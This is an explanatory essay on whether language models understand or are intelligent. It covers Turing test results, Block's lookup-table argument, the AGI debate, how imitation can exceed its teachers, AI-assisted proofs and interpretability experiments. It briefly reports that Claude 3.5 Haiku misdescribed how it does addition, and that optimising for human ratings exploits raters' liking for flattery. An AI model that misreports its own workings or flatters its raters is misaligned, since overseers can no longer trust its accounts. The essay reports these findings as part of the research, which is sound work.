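Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with two prompts each. Both prompts included some background and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The second, a "persona prompt", added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. They later repeated the test with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

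| System | Interrogators picked it as the human (5 minutes) | The same (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, objects that under the test's logic no machine should score higher. The objection has some force, because an interrogator who knew about GPT-4.5's 73% score could reverse every guess and usually identify it. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and some real people fit that idea badly.

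The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any better at reasoning, which is more revealing than the 73%. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, which works by spotting keywords. The game doesn't measure understanding, and most interrogators weren't looking for it. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ELIZA for a person because it was rude. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

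Later tests had similar results. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with relatively little training text and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They set no time limit and had the model write its own persona prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That criterion is easy to meet with so few judges, because the margin of error is about a third of a point either way on an accuracy scale from −1 to 1. Judges who relied on slang and grammar were wrong more often than right. Machines are still easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

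Jones and Bergen also call the test a measure of "substitutability", and they infer that such systems could take over the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. This may be true, but employers don't usually need a system to pass as human. A customer who wants a refund cares whether it arrives, and GPT-4.5 would process it just as well without its slang.

### A table of every conversation

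A longer test with better judges would be harder to pass by charm, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect test of this kind would not prove intelligence. He first improved Turing's idea as much as he could. He dropped the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

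Block imagines a very large team of programmers writing down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. A machine stores the whole list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each new sentence from the interrogator, it does the same with everything typed so far, until the hour is up. Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

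Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation contains perhaps 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say reduces the number to 10⁷⁵⁰, because only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine with one reply written on every atom could answer five remarks, which need 10⁷⁵ replies, but not six, which need 10⁹⁰.

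Block thought this made no difference. He was attacking a definition, and a definition fails if something could possibly satisfy it without being the thing defined. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion, so one could amend the definition to require that the replies come from a process that avoids it. Block answered that anyone who adds this requirement has already agreed with him that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the system, and this works as an argument against the definition.

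The size of the table matters to anyone who treats good answers as evidence of intelligence. If no physical machine can store a reply to everything, a machine that keeps talking sense on any topic must be doing something else. GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers are far too few to hold a separate reply even to each of Block's 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks, which outnumber them by more than 5,000 to one. But the model might still match whole families of remarks to stock patterns, which would make it an approximate look-up table. In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner treat this as the default hypothesis and argue that only research on the models' internal workings could overturn it. They review that research in the second part and conclude, with some qualifications, that the models do more than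 memorise and repeat.

Block did not intend his argument to cover every machine. He wrote that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, "the intelligence it exhibits is its own". He also suspected that a modest lookup table, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. That is a good reason to distrust a five-minute chat as evidence of intelligence, but a much weaker one when the evidence is a long record of solved problems.

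### The case that general intelligence is already here

Four researchers at UC San Diego, two of them philosophers, relied on that longer record in a commentary for Nature. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. There is no sharp threshold.
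2. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and which problems they solve. We don't look inside their heads.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
4. Current language models give us as much evidence of this kind as people do, and often more.
5. Therefore they have general intelligence.

The evidence for the fourth step comes in three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third,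 because hardly any human reaches it, and they did not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking.

They also answer several objections, some of which appear in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One objection is that language models have no model of the world. They reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. The philosopher Ali Hasan noted on the site that this conflicts with the Chinese Room argument, which they don't address. He is right, because the man in the room could also answer such questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Their reply is a reasonable account of functional understanding, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of whether giving the right answers amounts to understanding.

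Other critics say intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that bodies matter to many of these critics only because an intelligent being must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life. The objection is fair, but it applies less to an agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again.

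Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but speaks only when asked. Conner replied that general intelligence may well include forming new goals when a situation changes. Whether it does depends on what the term "general intelligence" is used for. An office could use such an oracle for a great deal of work, as long as someone kept thinking of questions to ask it.

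How to judge the argument depends on what it is meant to establish. If general intelligence is simply the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks, a system that does them has it, and only the range of tasks is open to dispute. But in Johnson's article, Belkin also speaks of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". Inferring a mind from performance does require showing that a mind is the best explanation for that performance, so rival explanations matter.

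Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked that inference in the Daily Nous discussion. He argues that a good inference to the best explanation uses everything we know, including where these systems came from. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not for someone who knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. Similarly, he thinks good conversation from a human, or even from an alien that had evolved, is better evidence of intelligence than the same conversation from a machine built to produce it, and he denies that this is prejudice.

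A language model learned from text by people who had thoughts and feelings, so it would produce sentences about thoughts and feelings whether or not it had any. Such sentences are therefore poor evidence of a mind. But a model's origin weakens the evidence only where it offers another explanation for the output, and it explains much less well how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Maudlin argues that no output could ever be enough on its own, because a look-up table could have produced it. Such a table would have to be larger than the universe, but he says language models prove that an unintelligent system can do well without being that large. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

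In a bolder reply published in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat both people and language models as black boxes to be compared by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, but engineers do know that a language model works by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without any reference to understanding. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

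No computer could meet that standard, since everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained every word a person says in terms of neurons, Vannacci's rule would imply that there was no longer any reason to call that person intelligent either. But an explanation at one level does not normally rule out an explanation at another. A chess program's move follows from the computer's circuits, and it also avoids losing the queen. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing what it learned to do. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, tells Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

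There is still an asymmetry between people and machines, though it is different from Vannacci's. Each of us knows from our own case that one human brain comes with understanding and experience. Other people have the same kind of brain, so we can infer that they understand and experience things too. Language models don't have such brains, so we can't make the same inference about them. This counts against the claim that they have minds, but not against the claim that they can do the work.

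A narrower and more damaging objection is that the definition shifts. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what *humans* can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics bring up tasks that involve moving or handling things. The alien on the radio might be very intelligent, but if it can't do what people do with their hands and eyes, it doesn't meet the definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that for many readers suggests superintelligence or an android from Star Trek. It concludes that human-level intelligence is a mix of intertwined abilities, so the answer to the headline question is yes in one sense and no in another.

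Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by limiting it to tasks that a person can do through a keyboard and a screen. They could then conclude that language models have general ability within that range. That claim is large and well supported, but smaller than the headline claim. How much smaller depends on which abilities general intelligence requires, and its formal definitions and scorecards differ on that.

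### What text alone can teach

Chen and colleagues also had to address the oldest complaint about language models, that they have only ever seen words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller meant their cable-tapping octopus to show that a system cannot learn what language means from its form alone. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots", now the most famous name for this complaint. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, because the model strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together. Johnson summarises the charge as being that such models only recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and therefore must fail on truly new problems.

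The word "therefore" joins two separate claims. The first is a prediction that the models must fail on new problems, and it was false, since language models have now proved new theorems. The second is that they understand nothing, which could be true however well they perform, as Searle's argument allows. A critic can consistently keep the second claim and drop the first, but can then no longer use the parrot comparison to predict what the models will be unable to do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes "already AGI" and "understands nothing" as mirror-image errors. People who make the first error treat broad performance as evidence of human-like understanding or experience, while those who make the second treat next-word prediction as proof that a system has no access to meaning.

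Another big reason the octopus failed with the bear is that it had overheard only the small talk of two people. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world would have come across plenty of advice about bears. So it is more useful to ask which things people rarely put into words, and whether models do worse at those.

Turing tests offer mixed evidence. Segersven and Henttonen describe a game among rock climbers in which a language model had mastered the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Yet Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine, probably because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. In the Finnish games, judges who looked for signs that a player had a body and was in a physical place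 did no better than chance, but they tried this in only 14 exchanges. The climbers may have done better because they knew in detail an experience that few people write about.

The leading models no longer learn from text alone, so the octopus argument now applies only to older systems, like the ChatGPT of 2022, and to whatever part of a newer model's knowledge comes from text.

### Why a talking machine seems to understand

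Fluent conversation persuades many people that a machine has a mind, even though it is weak evidence of one. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this by accident with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched each message for keywords, ranked by importance. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce a question about what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. The program swapped "you" and "me" where necessary, and saved sentences containing "my" to bring up again when it found no keyword. If all else failed, it used stock lines such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Block reports that a version took about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

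Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace it to a general human tendency to see minds. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that people evolved to err on the side of seeing an agent, because mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. Freire and colleagues suggest calling the tendency "linguistic pareidolia" when language triggers it, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

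Treating a machine as if it had a mind is often sensible, though. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which one assumes that a system has certain beliefs and goals and predicts that it will act accordingly. Anyone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win than to think about its circuits. It is also easier to predict a chatbot's next reply by asking what a helpful, well-read person would say than by doing billions of multiplications. Searle could accept that the stance works without accepting Dennett's account of belief, so its success doesn't settle which of them is right.

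The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to somebody lasts with them, while with ELIZA it fades quickly. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might produce a stronger ELIZA effect. Both explanations predict a lasting impression, so the impression isn't evidence for one over the other. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to help people judge, either. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators who knew a lot about language models, or who used them often, were no better than anyone else at telling which of their two partners was the machine.

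## Imitation, and whether it can exceed what it copies

When people say that a language model "merely imitates", they may mean any of three things. The model may copy particular texts, like a student who has memorised last year's answers. It may reproduce the surface of good writing, with the right vocabulary, tone and layout whether or not the content is right. Or it may have learned to do what the writers themselves did. Suppose someone asks for 4,817 times 362. A model that copies texts needs to have seen that exact problem. A model that reproduces only the surface will offer a seven-digit number ending in 4, because answers to such problems usually look like that. A model that has learned to multiply will answer 1,743,754.

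Training on next-token prediction can teach a model to memorise text, copy its surface patterns, or carry out the process that produced it, because training reinforces whatever helps predict the next token. Memorising is enough for a famous poem, and surface patterns are enough for most thank-you letters, but reliably predicting the last line of a long multiplication requires multiplying. The same model may do all three on one page. In Terwiesch's cranberry plant problem, ChatGPT named the right bottleneck after a calculation that contradicted it, so its answer had the surface of a good solution without the process.

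### How much human talk is imitation too

The objection usually assumes that people do something better than reproduce surface patterns. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that they do so very often. He described knowing how to write as knowing which second word best fits the first, which third word fits those two, and so on, and likewise which sentences and chapters go together. A machine with enough text can easily learn associations among a few items, which he called "low order correlations". Experts also have deep structures of concepts that don't reduce to such associations.

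After eighteen years of marking essays, Hanson thought the median student learned mostly the associations. When the correct answer to an exam question differed from the one those associations suggested, most students got it wrong. He called such talk "babbling" and also found it in polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and public intellectuals' remarks on quantum mechanics. He predicted that machines would get better at babbling and that people would respond by talking in ways machines could not yet manage, such as insider jokes.

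Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, examined samples that OpenAI had just published from GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3. They looked normal when she skimmed them, but careful reading revealed contradictions. A news story about unicorns gave them one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and in a fantasy battle scene, day turned to dusk as the morning mist cleared. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong when asked to look for mistakes. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation. Most could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had not seemed any brighter than the rest.

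Both essays rest on personal impressions. Several commenters on Constantin's post said they could usually tell from a conversation how clever somebody was. Another suggested that students "wing it" in technical subjects because learning them properly takes more effort than it is worth, which would mean they could do better if they had to. Constantin's experience with GPT-2 is also better evidence about how people read than about how they write, because somebody writing a press release about a real animal generally knows basic facts about it, such as how many horns it has.

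Even if Hanson and Constantin are right about most talk, the valuable part of human work may lie in the rest. A doctor might spend most of an appointment on familiar questions and reassurance, and two minutes noticing that the symptoms do not fit the obvious diagnosis. The patient may be paying mostly for those two minutes, when the correct answer differs from the one shallow associations suggest. Neither Hanson nor Constantin tried to measure how much paid work is like this. The reply also depends on an imitator being unable to handle those two minutes, or at least unable to handle them better than the doctors it learned from.

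### How an imitator can beat the people it copies

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) used a formal model to show how an imitator can outperform the people it copies. In the model, people learn some facts about the world and write down answers to questions, and a computer learns only to predict what they wrote. Cunningham found five ways the computer could still do better than the people, which he called noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge.

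The simplest way for an imitator to exceed what it copies is to average out noise. Suppose 25 experts value a house, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $10,000. Because the variances of independent errors add up, averaging 25 valuations divides the standard deviation by √25, or 5. A model that learned to give the average valuation would typically be wrong by about $2,000, although the valuations it learned from were typically wrong by about $10,000.

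Averaging does not reduce errors that the experts share. If they all miss a leak in the roof and so value the house $15,000 too high, the average is also $15,000 too high, and asking another thousand experts who missed the leak won't help. The average also isn't guaranteed to beat the best expert. If one of the 25 had a typical error of only $1,000, that expert would still be more accurate than the average.

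Specialization helps because people tend to write about what they know. The typical answer to a question about fish comes from somebody who knows about fish, so a model that predicts typical answers will sound like an expert on fish, and likewise on contracts. The method fails on subjects where the least reliable people write the most. Cunningham's example is astrology. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them matter-of-factly.

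Interpolation can produce answers that nobody had. In a simplified version of Cunningham's example, Ann knows that coffee, toast and eggs cost $12 together, and $7 without the eggs. Ben knows that the same breakfast costs $12, and $9 without the toast. Neither can work out the price of the coffee. A model that has learned from both can infer that the eggs cost $5 and the toast $3, so the coffee must cost $4.

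Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested several of these ideas with invented facts about fictional people and places, which a model could not already have known. In one experiment, each simulated expert believed the truth about only 20% of the facts and a randomly chosen falsehood about each of the rest. A model trained on what 100 such experts wrote answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts believed the true answer and the other 80 believed many different false ones, so the truth was the most common answer. But Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the most common answer may be wrong.

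A model with better priors than ours, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect, might find a regularity in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham suggests that such a model would answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on a given date, but might do better if asked to complete a record of where somebody *observed* Venus on that date. He knew of no clear example of a language model doing this.

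Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use to make judgments but cannot put into words. Most people can recognise a persuasive speech or a beautiful picture far more easily than they can produce one. If a model learns to predict those judgments accurately, a computer can search through many possible speeches for one that people will rate highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model was trained on human ratings, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters were looking for. This kind of search also exploits the raters' mistakes, such as a weakness for flattery.

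The model also shows when an imitator will do worse than people. If people write down only part of what they know, the computer learns less than they know. If they write confidently about things they don't know, it learns their guesses along with their knowledge. Imitators, and agents in particular, can also run into trouble in tasks with many steps, because a small mistake may lead to a situation that no expert was ever in. The imitator then has nothing to copy and is more likely to make further mistakes.

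### A chess student better than its teachers

In 2023, Cunningham had little evidence that language models did exceed people in these ways. An early demonstration came from chess, in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models on text records of games from the website Lichess. The models were given no board, rules or player ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a standard chess program.

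The models limited to ratings of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached around 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to take about 95% of the points in their games.

They did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a program picks a move other than its most probable one. Suppose ten weak players face the same position, and four would play the best move while the other six would each make a different blunder. A program that copies one of the ten at random finds the best move 40% of the time, while a program that always plays the most popular move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect imitator that chooses at random can never outperform its best teacher. Lowering the temperature increased the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average,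 and by more than five in some positions. This suggests that the model gained most at the few moments when a weak player would have blundered, which are like the doctor's two minutes.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves. They also warn that their experiment shows only that errors can be removed, not that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Finding such solutions requires something other than averaging.

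### Training without anyone to copy

Cunningham points out that programs learning chess or Go by playing against themselves are not imitating anybody, because they learn directly from wins and losses. The same is true of language models when they learn by trial and error on tasks whose results can be checked.

The difference matters most when almost everyone makes the same error. If 99 out of every 100 texts about a problem contain the same mistake, training by imitation pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1%, and penalises the model for giving that answer more often. But if the model makes 500 independent attempts and a program checks each one, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. Rewarding the correct attempts then makes the right answer more likely next time. With enough repetition, the model can come to prefer the right answer even though almost all the texts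 it learned from got it wrong.

This training is no longer imitation, but it starts from what the model learned by imitating human writing. That writing still has a large influence, because it determines which attempts the model makes at first. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, 500 attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to reward. People also choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers, and a carelessly written program will reward sloppy solutions.

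### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics then provided a much harder test than chess between weak players. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge overshadowed this result the same day by releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

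The models could not have copied these proofs from a finished text, because none existed, but there was unfinished work. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer case, though Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a distinct approach that, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready, so even a model that had read it would not have found Alpöge's argument there.

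The proof also can't be just a surface imitation of mathematics. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Constantin's acquaintances could overlook a unicorn with the wrong number of horns, but an equivalent error in a step of the proof would have made the check fail.

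Checking surely helped Claude, but a language model that only babbled could not have found a long proof just by having a checker throw away the nonsense. If a proof had just 20 steps, with 100 options at each step and only one of them right, there would be 10⁴⁰ combinations to try. Claude must have proposed useful steps far more often than chance would, and it is hard to see how it could have done that with only a grasp of mathematical style.

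A better objection is that the model recombined what mathematicians already knew. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler, related problem. Alpöge steered the work towards that analogy, and Claude did more of the technical work near the end. The proof also relies on many published results, which Rubinstein has listed, but mathematicians build on earlier results too. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. If recombining known ideas can produce such a connection, it isn't much of a limitation. It is still unclear how original the proof is, because it is so long and rough that, according to Williams, nobody can yet say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

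The proofs show that language models can do more than repeat texts, and that a system that starts by imitating people can do things no person has done. They also show that these systems have more than a superficial grasp of mathematics. They don't show that ChatGPT had more than a superficial grasp of law or medicine in 2022, since it was a much weaker model. Nor do they affect Searle's objection, which doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

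The proofs also don't show how well the models do where nobody can check the answer. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan as Lean checks a proof, so a model that learns to write one depends much more on what people have written about weddings and which plans they say they prefer. If those people all overlook parking for the guests, the model may well leave it out too.

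## Understanding in language models: definitions and experiments

Whether a language model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would understand mathematics depends on what "understand" means. People use the word in at least four ways, and each needs a different test.

### Four accounts of understanding

| Account | A system understands addition if it ... | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | gets sums right, including kinds it has not met before | Set it new sums |
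| **Model-based** | contains something organised the way numbers are, and uses it to get its answers | Look inside, change what is there and see whether the answers change to match |
| **Grounded** | connects numbers with things it can perceive and handle | Ask it to fetch three apples |
| **Experiential** | is aware of what a sum means | Nobody has an agreed test |

The functional account is the least demanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends describing these systems functionally, by the tasks they perform reliably.

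On the model-based account, understanding requires more than right answers. Part of the requirement, which Kim states mathematically, is that the relation between any two internal states should roughly match the relation between the things they stand for. Llama-2, a Meta model that learned only from text, comes close to this for geography, since researchers can read the approximate coordinates of cities from its internal numbers. Kim adds that tracking something isn't enough to grasp it, because a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. The internal states also have to drive the answers, whereas a shelf of books in alphabetical order mirrors the alphabet without using it to do anything.

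The Chinese Room concerns the experiential account most directly, because Searle relies on the man's own awareness that the Chinese stories mean nothing to him. Strictly, Searle's target was intentionality, the property of being about something, and one could hold that a state is about hamburgers even if nobody experiences anything. Anyone who holds this has to explain what makes the state about hamburgers, usually by appealing to the system's internal structure or its links to the world.

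### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, a legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a player must know what is on the board to tell which moves are legal. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate program for reading information from a network's internal numbers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probe recovered the full board position. A complex probe might have computed the position itself instead of reading it from the network, so the next experiment matters more. They changed the internal numbers as if one disc had changed colour, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. Neel Nanda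 and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe also works if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

On the model-based account, this result is good evidence that the network understood Othello positions. It doesn't show understanding on accounts that require grounding or conscious experience, because the network had never seen a disc and nobody knows whether it is conscious.

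The network may still not use its board for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on Othello, then gave them small invented tasks that assigned each position a random answer of 0 or 1. A network that relies on positions should give the same answer whenever two different orders of moves lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71.

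When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one. It had kept the information needed to predict moves but lost some of the rest. The two sets of results are compatible because a network can use an internal board for the task it learned and make little use of it when the task changes.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude

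Othello networks are tiny and do only one task, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They divided the model's activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and mapped which features influenced which others. They then checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

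In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Features for Texas became active before it produced this answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. On the model-based account, this is evidence of understanding for the same reason that the result with the altered Othello board is.

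The team also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and the method it actually used from having to predict the answers.

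The addition result fits the functional account, because the method works. Its implications for the model-based account are less clear. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Nikankin and colleagues in which models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a narrow pattern of numbers. Someone who thinks that understanding addition requires one general procedure would not count this as understanding. The addition result also matters for the experiential account, because a model that misdescribes how it adds is an unreliable source on whether it has experiences. People often can't describe their own methods accurately either, as with the cricketers who catch balls without knowing the equations.

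The same research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it produces one token at a time, does some planning when it writes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyme words became active before the model began the second line, and suppressing the planned word changed the line.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort findings like these into three tiers. Their account is model-based because they take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that explains them.

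Their main example of the conceptual tier is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. It reached its strongest activity only for this bridge, which suggests that it did not represent bridges in general. The researchers then set its activity to ten times the normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model normally answered that it had none, but now it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and mentioned its beautiful orange colour.

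This shows that the feature controls what the model says about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that the feature only correlates with the bridge and isn't *about* it. They answer that, on some theories of concepts, a state represents something if it responds to that thing and the system uses the state to succeed at tasks. A reader who accepts one of those theories should count the feature as a representation. Searle did not accept them, so experiments that force features up or down would not have changed his mind.

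The principled tier draws on "grokking", in which a network that has long done little more than memorise its training examples abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. One researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Grokking usually comes with a drop in the network's internal complexity, which suggests that a simpler rule has replaced the memorised examples.

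Kim describes a case where Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2) and worked out the rule it had learned. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotation. Nobody had put this method into the training data or the design. The network could also correctly answer sums it had not seen, so in this case it had both functional and model-based understanding.

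Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that language models generally work this way. They think memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and real principles coexist in the same model, so it is more useful to ask which of them produces a given answer.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why. Newton's law says that gravity between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

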